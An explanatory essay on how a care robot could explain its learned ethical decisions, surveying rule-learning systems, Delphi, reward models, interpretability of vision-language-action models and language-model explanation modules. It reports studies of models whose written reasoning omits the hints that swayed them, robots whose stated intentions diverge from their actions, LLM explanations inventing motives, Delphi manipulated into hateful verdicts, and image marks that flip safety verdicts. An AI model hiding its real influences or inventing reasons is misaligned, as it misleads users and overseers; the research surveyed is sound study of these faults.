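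The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment or accept the decision as final. They agreed more about medication reminders. Mrs Hall's case is about reminders if she forgot what the tablet is for, but about accepting a patient's decision if she has thought it over and doesn't want it. Anderson and Anderson say that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. By that standard, the robot should find out which situation it is in before it applies any learned rule, and refer the case to a person if she has decided against the tablet.

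### Rules with exceptions

Learned rules can also take forms other than lower bounds on numbers. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) combined inductive logic programming with answer set programming, a way of writing rules that hold unless the program has information to the contrary. They applied the combination to a customer-service chatbot, whose trainer enters conversations and labels each reply as ethical or unethical.

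The worked example shows how much an early rule can depend on a single case. The first reply claimed, without evidence, that a product was a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer labelled it unethical. From this case, the program learned the rule that every answer is unethical. An explanation module could have quoted that rule accurately and still confused the customer. Given an acceptable answer backed by evidence, the program then narrowed the rule to answers without supporting evidence. It learned a rule against spreading false beliefs from later cases.

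*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that monitors conversations with customers. One rule it learned is that using an emotive slogan is unethical if the slogan is not relevant to the customer's question. Suppose a customer asks about a product's features and is told that it is environmentally friendly. Without information about relevance, the program treats the slogan as irrelevant and labels the reply unethical. If someone then adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the program withdraws that label. When no rule applies, a human expert labels the case and the program learns a new rule from it.

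The prototype outputs the justification with the verdict, which suits an explanation module well, especially when the verdict depends on missing information. Suppose Mrs Hall's robot had a rule to tell her daughter about refusals unless it had a record that the refusal was informed. It could say, "I had no record that you had discussed this with your doctor," and Mrs Hall could then supply the missing fact. A module that reported only the two refusals would leave out the robot's assumption that they were not informed.

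Dyoub and colleagues tested the prototype on very few examples. They say one of their main difficulties was a shortage of cases, partly because privacy makes ethical data hard to collect, and they published a web application to gather more. Neither system controlled a robot, and a person still had to specify which facts could appear in the learned rules.

### Robot constitutions

Language models can follow rules in ordinary sentences, so a robot's learned ethics no longer has to take the form of numbers or logic. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions &amp; Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the word "constitution" for a list of such rules that a developer places at the start of the model's prompt. The team, from Google DeepMind, generated constitutions from data:

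1. They took ordinary images from homes and offices, many of them recorded by robots.
2. A vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made it.
3. The vision-language model wrote possible situations and instructions for the new image, some desirable and some not, along with rules that would prevent the undesirable ones.
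4. The team assembled constitutions from these rules and used an automatic process to amend them.

They tested the results on ASIMOV, a collection of safety questions based on such images, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. Amending one generated constitution raised its agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The highest agreement with a generated constitution was 84.3%, better than with human-written constitutions or none, but this still leaves disagreement on about one question in six.

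In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro classifies the instruction as a violation, gives fire as the reason, suggests turning off the stove first, and cites a rule about addressing potential hazards. For Mrs Hall, a similar system might cite the rule "I should tell a family member if someone repeatedly refuses essential medicine." She could understand this rule far more easily than a list of bounds, and a care manager could edit it without learning any logic.

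But even when a rule is readable, people may not be able to see how it was applied. In GenEth, anyone can check with simple subtraction whether a clause covers a case. With a constitution, the language model decides what counts as "essential" or "repeatedly" inside a neural network, where the decision can't be checked that way. The rule it cites may not have caused the decision either, since a model that already avoids fires might have rejected the chef's instruction without any constitution. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that very short, general constitutions rely more on the underlying model being well-intentioned, which implies that some of the behaviour comes from the model rather than the text.

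A developer could test whether the robot needed the cited rule by deleting it and running the same case again. If the robot still messages Mrs Hall's daughter, the rule wasn't necessary, although another rule in the list might have led to the same message. The 84.3% figure doesn't show whether the cited rule produced the model's verdict, because it only measures how often the verdict matched people's. The amendments may even make explanations less informative, since they tend to make constitutions more general. "I should address potential hazards" covers more situations than a rule about refused medicine, but Mrs Hall would learn very little from it about why her daughter got a message.

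## Explaining ethics learned by a neural network

A robot constitution gives the explanation module some text to quote, but a neural network that learns ethical judgements directly from examples or feedback contains no rules, ranking or bounds to look up. The module has to estimate the reason for an action from the network's inputs, outputs and internal activity. Several methods do this, but any of them could give Mrs Hall a plausible but wrong answer.

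### Two ways for a network to learn ethics

Delphi is a language model that judges everyday actions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained it on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On situations it had not seen in training, its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time. It outputs a verdict and a short phrase such as "it's rude", but gives no reason. Jiang and colleagues describe it as an "otherwise opaque neural model".

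Delphi processes text and does not control a robot, but a developer could give a similar network a description of each option at 19:00 and have the robot take the one with the best verdict. Because Delphi predicts what people would say, the most faithful general answer would be "I expected most people to approve of telling your daughter." This answer explains what caused the robot's choice but hardly justifies it, since Mrs Hall could ask why strangers' approval should decide who hears about her health.

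Robots can also learn from preferences. People compare two ways the robot could act and pick the better one, and a network called a reward model learns to give the preferred action a higher score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two actions, a common formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The developer then trains a second network, the policy, to choose actions that the reward model scores highly. Suppose the reward model scores telling Mrs Hall's daughter at +0.10 and accepting the refusal at −0.10. The difference is 0.20, so the model predicts that 55% of people would prefer telling her. If the robot said "Most people would want your daughter to know", it would report that prediction accurately, but Mrs Hall would not learn how small the predicted majority was.

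### Why there is no stored reason

A GenEth rule consists of a few bounds, whereas what Delphi learned is spread over 11 billion numerical weights, which control how strongly artificial neurons affect one another. An engineer cannot look up the neuron for privacy and read its value. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), this is because a feature, meaning a pattern of activity that a person can interpret, usually involves many neurons, and a single neuron can contribute to many seemingly unrelated features.

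The output also depends on many features at once. In Mrs Hall's case, these could include the type of tablet, her tone of voice, the time of day and how often her daughter visits, and perhaps none of them alone would have been enough to produce that output.

Tracing the decision to the training data is difficult too. In the GenEth example, the developer could test whether Mr Reed's case mattered by having the system relearn the rule without it. Training Delphi took about 72 hours on specialised hardware, so testing its 1.7 million judgements this way, one at a time, would take about 14,000 years. Most individual judgements probably make little difference, since Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of its training examples and 93.2% with all of them.

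Some individual training examples do have a lasting effect. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that reward models for language models memorise some preferences instead of generalising from them. The most heavily memorised included preferences for very brief answers, sometimes a single word. If a robot's reward model memorised one rater's unusual judgement in the same way, that judgement could have led to the message to Mrs Hall's daughter, and the developer would have no particular reason to look for it.

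With preference training, the module must also distinguish the reward model from the policy. The reward model shaped the policy during training, but only the policy was choosing actions at 19:00. The reward model's scores show what the developer trained the policy to do, which may differ slightly from what the policy learned.

### When the model has changed since

A simple weighted sum shows what can go wrong when a robot keeps learning and the module consults its current weights. In this version of the case, the robot has learned weights of 0.50 for preventing harm, 0.30 for respecting autonomy and 0.20 for doing good. Telling the daughter scores +1, −2 and +1 on those duties, which gives

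0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × (−2) + 0.20 × 1 = +0.10

Overnight the robot processes new feedback, and 0.05 moves from preventing harm to autonomy.

| Model | Weights (harm, autonomy, good) | Tell the daughter | Accept the refusal | Remind again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 19:00 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Next morning | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.35 |

If Mrs Hall asks about the message at breakfast, a module that consults the current model will find that accepting her refusal was the better option. It might tell her that the message was a mistake, even though the robot followed the weights it had at the time. A module designed to justify whatever the robot did would be worse, because it could cite preventing harm without indicating that the robot would now act differently.

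In this example, anyone can compare the two sets of weights and see what changed. Real networks have no such readable weights. Comparing 11 billion numbers before and after an update would show that most had changed slightly, but not that autonomy now counted for more.

Delphi changed after its release. Visitors to its public website soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, according to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, and the site added a disclaimer within days. Jiang and colleagues later had people check and correct its answers to 78,131 queries from the website, then trained a new version, Delphi+, on the results. They tested both versions on 8,094 statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right. Delphi got 1.3% wrong and Delphi+ 0.7%, so at least about 50 verdicts must have changed. Anyone who used Delphi+ to explain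 one of those would be explaining a verdict that the original Delphi never gave.

The specification for Mrs Hall's robot deals with this by keeping a copy of any learned model, which takes a lot of storage if the network is large. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Delphi takes 22 GB, so a robot that updated every night would need almost 2 TB to cover 90 days. A model with 450 million weights would need 81 GB over the same period. Updating once a month would cut either figure to about a thirtieth, and the robot would also behave the same way for weeks at a time.

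### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. For a picture, the result is usually a heat map of the areas that mattered, and for text it is a score for each word. The shares are exact when the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The table uses the 19:00 weights and compares telling the daughter with each alternative.

| Duty | Telling compared with accepting | Telling compared with reminding |
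|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| Respecting autonomy | −1.20 | −0.30 |
| Doing good | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Total | +0.20 | +0.40 |

The module could use the middle column to tell Mrs Hall, "Preventing harm and doing good counted in favour of the message, your autonomy counted against it, and the reasons in favour were slightly stronger."

Shortening that answer is risky. Autonomy has the largest share, so a module that named only the most important factor would name the one that counted against the message. If it named the two largest and left out doing good, their shares would add up to −0.20, which points to accepting the refusal. The shares also depend on the alternative. When the alternative is another reminder, preventing harm has the largest share. These problems arise even with three features and a formula that anyone can check.

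Real networks raise further problems because they do not simply add up their inputs. Suppose one refusal would never lead to a message, but two always do. Neither refusal has any effect alone, so the method needs a convention for dividing the credit. Shapley values, a popular choice, average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, which gives each refusal half the credit. The explanation "Your first refusal contributed 50%" would then reflect the convention as much as the robot.

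The inputs to a real network are also sounds, words and pixels, not duties. A heat map over the transcript might highlight "I don't want it". This would confirm that the refusal affected the decision, but Mrs Hall already suspects that. She still wouldn't know why the robot treated a refusal as a reason to contact her daughter.

### Simpler stand-in models

Another approach is to train a small, readable model to imitate the network and then explain the small model. For example, a developer might run the network on 1,000 simulated evenings and find that a simple rule matches its choices on 940 of them: tell a relative if someone refuses an essential tablet twice, and otherwise accept the refusal. The module could then say, "I tell a relative when someone refuses an essential tablet twice."

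That sentence is wrong for 60 of the evenings. The module can at least check whether the rule and the network give the same result for Mrs Hall's evening, and give no explanation if they don't. But even when the results match, the network may be using different information from the rule. If the second refusal always came after 18:30 in the simulations, the network might be responding to the time of day. To find out, the developer would have to simulate evenings with two refusals before 18:30.

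A local stand-in imitates the network only for situations close to the one in question. It can match the network better there, but the developer has to decide what "close" means, and a different decision can produce a different explanation. Mrs Hall may also apply the explanation too widely, for example by using a rule that fits evenings with a refused tablet to predict what the robot would do if she fell.

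### Counterfactual changes

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the situation that would have changed the action. With the 19:00 weights, lowering the score for telling on preventing harm from +1 to 0 reduces its total to −0.40. The robot would then accept the refusal, which has a higher total of −0.10. The module could say, "If I had expected the message to prevent no harm, I would have accepted your refusal." Mrs Hall can understand this without knowing about the weights, and the developer can check it by running the saved model on the changed facts.

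There is usually more than one such change. The robot would also have accepted the refusal if telling had scored −1 instead of +1 on doing good. "If the message had made you worse off in other ways, I would have accepted your refusal" is therefore just as true, and which of the two sentences the module gives will affect what Mrs Hall thinks the robot was concerned about.

Counterfactuals can also expose verdicts with no sensible principle behind them. The Carnegie Council reports Delphi's verdicts on how much to spend on Christmas presents for one's own children: $15 is reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million are okay, and $15 billion is wasteful. A module could truthfully explain the approval of $15 million by saying that $15 billion would have been too much, but few people would accept that as a reason.

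In other cases, the change that alters the verdict has nothing to do with ethics. *SAVeS* (2026) describes ways to influence vision-language models that judge whether an instruction is safe to carry out in a pictured scene. Marking part of the picture, or adding a phrase that directs attention to it, can switch the verdict between safe and unsafe even though the scene is the same. An explanation based on such a change would help a developer find a fault. It would baffle Mrs Hall, though she might reasonably conclude that the robot should not be making the decision.

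The method is more useful when developers apply it to many cases. The human rights test of Delphi, for example, combined 38 rights with 213 groups, so that statements about the same right differed only in the group. Delphi got 6.07% of the statements wrong for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people, and none wrong for groups defined by gender. Someone reading a single verdict would not notice this difference. The developer of Mrs Hall's robot could change only her accent or address and see whether the robot still messages her daughter.

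### Recovering values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would make a robot's observed actions the best ones. The result could be a set of weights, which the explanation module might put into words as "I act as if preventing harm matters more to me than your autonomy."

We can infer very little about the robot's weights from one message. The robot prefers telling the daughter whenever its weights on preventing harm and doing good add up to more than twice its weight on autonomy. This condition holds if the weights are 0.50 on preventing harm, 0.30 on autonomy and 0.20 on doing good, and it still holds if the weights on preventing harm and doing good are swapped. The robot would send the same message in both cases, but "I put preventing harm first" would be true only in the first. As with the GenEth cases, observing more evenings like this one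 would not show which weights the robot has.

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to work out which moral theory best fits Delphi's answers. Delphi rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) points out that this rating does not show which theory fits best. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total consequences, would accept the first action. A deontologist, who thinks some actions are wrong whatever their consequences, would reject both but still consider killing four people worse. Researchers can tell the theories apart only by asking Delphi questions on which the theories lead to different answers.

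Even with better questions, the recovered values, like intentions read from a policy graph, summarise the robot's behaviour and may not have influenced its decision. The module should therefore say "I act as if" rather than "because".

### Looking inside vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. If Mrs Hall's robot had an arm, such a model might control how it offered her the tablet, including how quickly it moved and how close it came to her face. These details can be respectful or intrusive even though nobody wrote a rule about them.

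Researchers study what happens inside these models mainly by probing and steering. A probe is a small program that learns to read information from the network's internal activity. In steering, researchers change that activity and check whether the robot's behaviour changes too. Steering gives better evidence for an explanation than probing because it tests what causes the behaviour.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that make related words more likely, such as words about speed. In simulation, switching on groups of "fast" neurons made the robot's hand move about 28% farther on average than switching on "slow" ones. On a real arm, the "low" group produced the lowest lifts and the "slow" group the smallest planned movements, but the "high" and "fast" groups made little difference.

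With evidence like this, a module could say, "I moved slowly because features linked to slowness were active." But Häon and colleagues warn that one group can mix different behaviours, such as slow and careful with slow and stuck. If Mrs Hall heard that the robot was being careful when it was stuck, she might wait instead of calling for help. A feature's meaning can also shift between models, between tasks and over time, so the developer would have to recheck the labels after each update.

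Probes can be very accurate and still mislead. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that, in five vision-language-action models, a probe could identify with over 99% accuracy the type of instruction each model had received. Yet when one of the models, π0.5, was told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. A module that relied on the probe could report that the robot had registered the word "don't", and Mrs Hall would naturally assume that this had affected what it did.

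Grant and colleagues also tested how often the models completed simulated tasks without any instruction.

| Model | Type of task | Success with instruction | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | The scene makes the task clear | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| π0.5 | The scene makes the task clear | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5 | The scene leaves the task open | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | The scene makes the task clear | 89.2% | 0.0% |

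The module needs evidence about the particular model and type of task before it can use even the simple explanation "I did it because you asked me to," which is probably the most natural one a robot could give. On these tasks, that explanation would be right for SmolVLA but misleading for OpenVLA-OFT, because the robot would nearly always have done the same thing unasked.

In another experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded the internal activity of π0.5 during one task and inserted it while the model performed another. In simulation, the robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They repeated this with a real arm after moving the object 10 to 15 cm, and the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without the inserted activity, it went to the new position. The activity that seemed to represent "pick up the toy" was closer to "move to this point".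 The effect varied between models, and SmolVLA followed the recorded task only about half the time.

Many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity as a few active features from a long list. Grant and colleagues switched off these features one at a time, and nothing changed in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, probably because other features carried the same information. Naming one feature as the reason for a robot's movement would therefore often be arbitrary.

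The list of features may not be stable either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder can work well even if its features aren't reproducible. Some features also reflect memorised training episodes. *RoboIRS* (2026) cites work that separates these from features for movements the robot can reuse elsewhere, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts features similarly, partly by how many episodes they appear in. A developer could use this sorting to tell when a robot was repeating a demonstration instead of responding to Mrs Hall.

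Most of this work concerns speed, height, objects and locations. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ethics. It describes a safety system that measures how strongly concepts such as "knife" or "gasoline" are present in a robot model's internal activity. An explanation module could use these measurements to say, "I detected a knife." It could not add "and I knew it was dangerous", because a separate language model supplied the harmfulness scores. To explain Mrs Hall's message, the module would need a feature for respecting someone's autonomy, and none of these studies found one. The field is also young. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) reports finding no earlier systematic study of how such models internally process different kinds of changes to their instructions.

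### Putting a readable check over a learned policy

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and add a readable rule check that allows or blocks each action the network proposes. For Mrs Hall's robot, one rule could be "send no messages between 22:00 and 07:00 unless she has fallen". If the network proposed a message about a tablet at 23:00, the check would block it, and the module could tell her daughter exactly why the message did not arrive until morning.

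At 19:00 the same check lets the message through. If Mrs Hall then asks why the robot told her daughter, the check can show only that no rule forbade it. The reason for proposing the message is still somewhere in the network. A rule check is therefore much better for explaining why the robot didn't do something than why it did.

Some checks are neural networks too. *HazardArena* (2026) tests a safety layer in which a vision-language model receives the instruction, the planned interaction and a picture, then allows or refuses the action and gives a short reason. It refused to let the robot put a metal utensil into a power socket because of the risk of electric shock. With both text and pictures, the larger of the two models tested caught 83.3% of unsafe scenarios and wrongly refused 13.8% of safe ones. In one missed case, it let the robot throw away valuables because it classified this as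 harmless. Such a layer adds another opaque decision, and the reasons it gives need the same scrutiny as any other explanation from a language model.

In a stronger design, the policy proposes several actions and the robot chooses between them using a readable ranking. If the policy proposed telling the daughter and reminding Mrs Hall again, a robot whose ranking put preventing harm first would tell the daughter, and the module could explain that choice fully. The module still could not explain why the policy never proposed warning Mrs Hall first, an option the Andersons' eldercare robot had. A log of every proposal would at least show that the option was missing.

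Jiang and colleagues mixed rules and learned judgements more closely in DelphiHYBRID. For "shooting a bear to save your child", the system collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole action, on paraphrases of it and on its parts, such as shooting a bear (negative) and saving your child (positive). It adds verdicts from rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's moral principles, such as "do not kill". It then looks for contradictions and uses an optimisation procedure to reach a final verdict, in this case neutral. A person can see which judgements conflicted and which the procedure rejected, but Delphi's verdict on each part remains opaque.

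Compared with Delphi, the hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on extreme questions designed to trip the system up and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones. For a robot in someone's home, the small loss on ordinary questions seems reasonable in exchange for being able to trace part of the decision.

### Are simplified explanations false?

In 2017 Charisi and colleagues concluded that if an explanation of a complex system is simple enough for people to follow, it must be partly inaccurate or completely false, because it leaves out most of the factors in the system's decision. They compared such explanations to telling small children that babies come from a shop.

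This objection treats an incomplete explanation as a false one. "Your two refusals were among the main reasons" can be true even if thousands of other features had small effects. An omission matters if the missing features could have reversed the result. In the attribution example, the message won by only 0.20, and leaving out the smallest share reversed the total. If the message had won by 2.00, the same omission would have done little harm. A module could name enough factors to account for the choice and, when a short list can't do that, say that the decision was close. With a real network, though, it can only estimate the shares, so the objection still has some force.

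In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't match an opaque model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the opaque model. If explanations are right 90% of the time, the listener doesn't know which 10% are wrong. Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, and disputes the common belief that these must be less accurate. One of her examples is a short set of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

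Her argument is strongest where a decision depends on a few meaningful inputs, as in Mrs Hall's case once the robot has recognised the refusals and scored its options. With only three duties and three options, a GenEth rule or a short list of weights could make the same choice as a neural network. The argument is harder to apply to recognising a refusal in mumbled speech or handing over a glass of water, where the inputs are sounds and pixels. It also depends on people agreeing on the scores. Delphi's developers used examples partly because they doubted that abstract rules could cope with the variety of everyday situations. A readable model may leave out something important and make a bad decision, even if its explanation is clear.

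Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object to critics' demand for a full account of a machine's inner workings, because we do not demand one from people. We accept explanations from doctors and judges in terms of beliefs, goals and reasons, although people cannot inspect their own brains and their sincere accounts of their choices are often incomplete or wrong. A care worker who had phoned Mrs Hall's daughter, for example, might have said she was worried about the tablet when she had really called because her shift was ending.

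The comparison with human explanations is a fair answer to anyone who rejects every simplified explanation, but it is a weaker defence of a module that gives false ones. A care worker's mistaken account affects one family, while the same faulty module could mislead people in thousands of homes. Mrs Hall also has a lifetime's experience of judging when people are making excuses, and very little of judging when a robot's explanation is wrong. Developers can also test a robot's explanation in ways nobody can test a care worker's, such as saving the model that made the decision, changing one fact and running it again. If a simple test could have shown that an explanation was false, the fact that people sometimes get their own reasons wrong does not excuse it.

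## Using language models to explain the robot's actions

A language model can turn Mrs Hall's log into a friendly answer, however she words her question, but it can also add a reason that had nothing to do with the message. The risk depends on how the robot uses the model. In some robots, other software makes the decisions and the language model only puts the record into words. In others, the language model also chooses the action, and the explanation module prompts it to explain that choice.

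### From log to sentence

A module that uses a language model only for wording works in four steps:

1. It turns the robot's data into short text entries with times.
2. It retrieves the entries that bear on the question.
3. It puts those entries and the question into the model's prompt.
4. The model writes the answer.

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, which explains why a robot failed at a household task. The software detects objects and sounds, and works out relations between the objects, such as "inside" or "on top of". It adds an entry to a log whenever a relation changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a step of its plan. GPT-4 then goes through the steps in order and answers yes or no to whether each one succeeded. At the first "no", the program retrieves every entry up to that moment and asks GPT-4 for the cause. If every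 step succeeded but the task still failed, it asks what was wrong with the plan.

In one example, the robot tries to put a pot on the stove with nothing in its gripper. An entry from eight seconds earlier records the sound of something dropping, so GPT-4 explains that the robot dropped the pot on the way.

In simulation, where the system received perfect information about objects, human judges rated 88.4% of its explanations correct and informative when the robot had carried out a step badly, and 84.2% when the plan was wrong. In tests on only 30 recordings of a real robot arm, the figures fell to 68.8% (11 of 16) and 78.6% (11 of 14), mostly because of perception errors.

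Liu and colleagues also tried having the language model condense the log before explaining the failure. With this change, only 37.5% of the explanations were good on the real recordings of badly executed steps. In a simulated example, the condensed log mentioned that the robot had failed to pick up an egg but left out that the fridge was closed. Developers should therefore select log entries by fixed rules where possible. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) also picks out key events before a language model narrates a real robot's work.

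The REFLECT scores do not separate explanations that left out the cause from explanations that invented one. This matters a lot for Mrs Hall, who can ask again if something is missing but has no reason to question a convincing invention. The system looks for physical causes of failure, so Mrs Hall's module would need a search that also retrieves the 19:00 decision and settings.

### Answering from weeks of memory

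Finding the right entries gets harder as the robot's record grows. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (2024) arranges the record as a tree, with raw data at the bottom and summaries above. A language model opens one branch after another until it finds what the user asked about.

*Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) extended this method and ran it for several weeks on ARMAR-7, a humanoid robot. The system builds the tree as events happen and deletes old entries that a language model considers irrelevant. This reduced memory size by 45% and computation per question by 35%. If someone asks about a deleted detail, the system tells them it was deleted and turns their feedback into a written rule about what to keep.

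The drawback is that the robot is most likely to fail when a user first asks about a type of event. In the simulated tests, systems that deleted entries answered about half as many first-round questions correctly as a similar system that kept everything. Accuracy improved when users later asked about similar events. An initial failure may be acceptable for "Where did you put my keys?", but Mrs Hall should not have to go without an explanation before the robot learns that messages to her daughter matter. Her decision records take up so little space that the developer can exempt them from deletion.

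Most of the system's remaining errors happened because the language model did not find information that was still in the tree. While the robot was active, new events took an average of 47 seconds to enter the tree, and 7.2 minutes at worst. If Mrs Hall's daughter phoned within half a minute of the message and Mrs Hall asked the robot about it, such a module might find no record of it. The module should read recent decisions directly from the log.

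### A supported answer and an invented one

Suppose Mrs Hall's module retrieves the right entries and prompts a language model to answer "Why did you tell my daughter?" The table breaks down two answers the model might produce.

| Answer | Claim | Support in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "I understood you to refuse your tablet at 18:00 and again at 18:30." | Both replies, classified as refusals |
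| Supported | "Telling your daughter then scored higher than accepting that or reminding you again." | 19:00 decision: +1, −1 and −1 |
| Supported | "My settings give preventing harm twice the weight of your own choice." | *h* = 2, *a* = 1 |
| Supported | "The care manager approved those settings on 2 March." | Ethics version 7 |
| Invented motive | "You refused your tablet twice," | Both replies |
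| Invented motive | "and I was worried that you were feeling low." | None |
| Invented motive | "I know your daughter likes to be kept informed," | None |
| Invented motive | "so I let her know." | 19:00:02 message |

The invented answer is shorter and warmer, and Mrs Hall might well prefer it. Half of its claims are accurate, which makes the rest easier to believe. It resembles what a care worker might say, and language models learn from a lot of text where people explain themselves this way. But it leaves out the weights and the care manager, so Mrs Hall might blame her daughter for wanting constant reports, when the person to talk to is the care manager.

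The supported answer is faithful because separate software, not the language model, calculated the scores and chose the message. The log therefore contains everything needed to explain that choice.

### Robots that write before they move

Some newer robots use a model that works through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before it acts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes two such models that work together on real robots. One plans the task, talks to the user and can search the web. The other, a vision-language-action model, turns each instruction into movements and can write out its next steps before moving.

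For example, when a humanoid robot packed a bag, the text described its next step, picking up a yellow tennis ball with its left hand, and then the arm movement. After a water bottle slipped from the robot's right hand and landed near its left, the next text described picking up the bottle with the left hand.

Google DeepMind measured better performance on multi-step tasks when the movement model wrote such text. It makes a separate claim, based on qualitative evidence, that people can use the text to inspect the robot's plans and predict its next steps. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve performance.

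The packing robot's text also describes what it will do without explaining why. Mrs Hall would learn nothing new from "Next step: message the daughter." The planning model would have to supply a reason for the message, and the module would need evidence that this reason had influenced the choice.

### Hint tests on text

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published an influential test of such evidence in 2025, using language models that answered written questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the design with 12 models whose weights are publicly available:

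1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor.
3. If it switches to the hinted answer, the researcher counts the hint as an influence.
4. A second language model judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges that influence.

Young reports Chen and colleagues' finding that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the 2026 test, the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the overall rate was 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 74.8%, possibly because the new hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous or the model had changed. Judging the same 2026 answers a different way raised the overall rate to 82.6%. A developer therefore can't apply a published rate to a robot.

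How often models acknowledged an influential hint also depended heavily on the type of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of those presented as coming from an illicitly obtained answer key, but only 53.9% of those attributed to an expert and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. This is a bad sign for a robot in a family home, where many of the influences on it will be the opinions of relatives and care workers.

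A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. If the developer of Mrs Hall's robot saves only what it tells her, the log may leave out the only text that mentioned what really influenced the robot.

Models trained to reason at length do better on this kind of test than older ones. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. This is a fair point, since a text can omit one influence and still name others that were real. But Mrs Hall would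 still want to know if the omitted influence was a remark by her daughter.

### Tests on robot models

Another type of test changes the reasoning text and checks whether the result changes too. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used it on written questions, and researchers have since applied it to models that control robots and cars. The experiments described here used simulations or recorded and edited driving scenes, not robots in people's homes.

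Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, studied DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm and writes a new text before every ten movement steps. They selected texts that stated an intention to grasp or release something, then measured how the robot's fingers moved. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved less than 2 mm in 76.1%. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, because the arm may still have been on its way to the object, but this is less likely to explain the opposite movements. When the stated intention was to release, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened.

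The team then replaced the text and ran the same 100 simulated episodes again.

| Text given to DeepThinkVLA | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Reasoning with the action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Changing the text altered some gripper commands, but not in the direction the new text called for. A module that read out this robot's reasoning to explain its movements would often mislead the listener.

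In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) got a very different result from the same model. When they changed the object names in its instructions, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box", its success rate fell sharply. When they also gave it the reasoning it would have written for the original instruction, its success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points but remained 38.0 points below normal.

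The tasks probably explain the difference. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks in which only language determined the goal, and after they corrupted the instruction, only the reasoning text still named the right object. In Karnik and colleagues' test, the robot had a correct instruction and could do without the reasoning text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which reports experiments on text, also links the causal role of written reasoning to task difficulty. A language model can easily choose between three options for Mrs Hall's tablet, so it may not need its written reasoning to do so.

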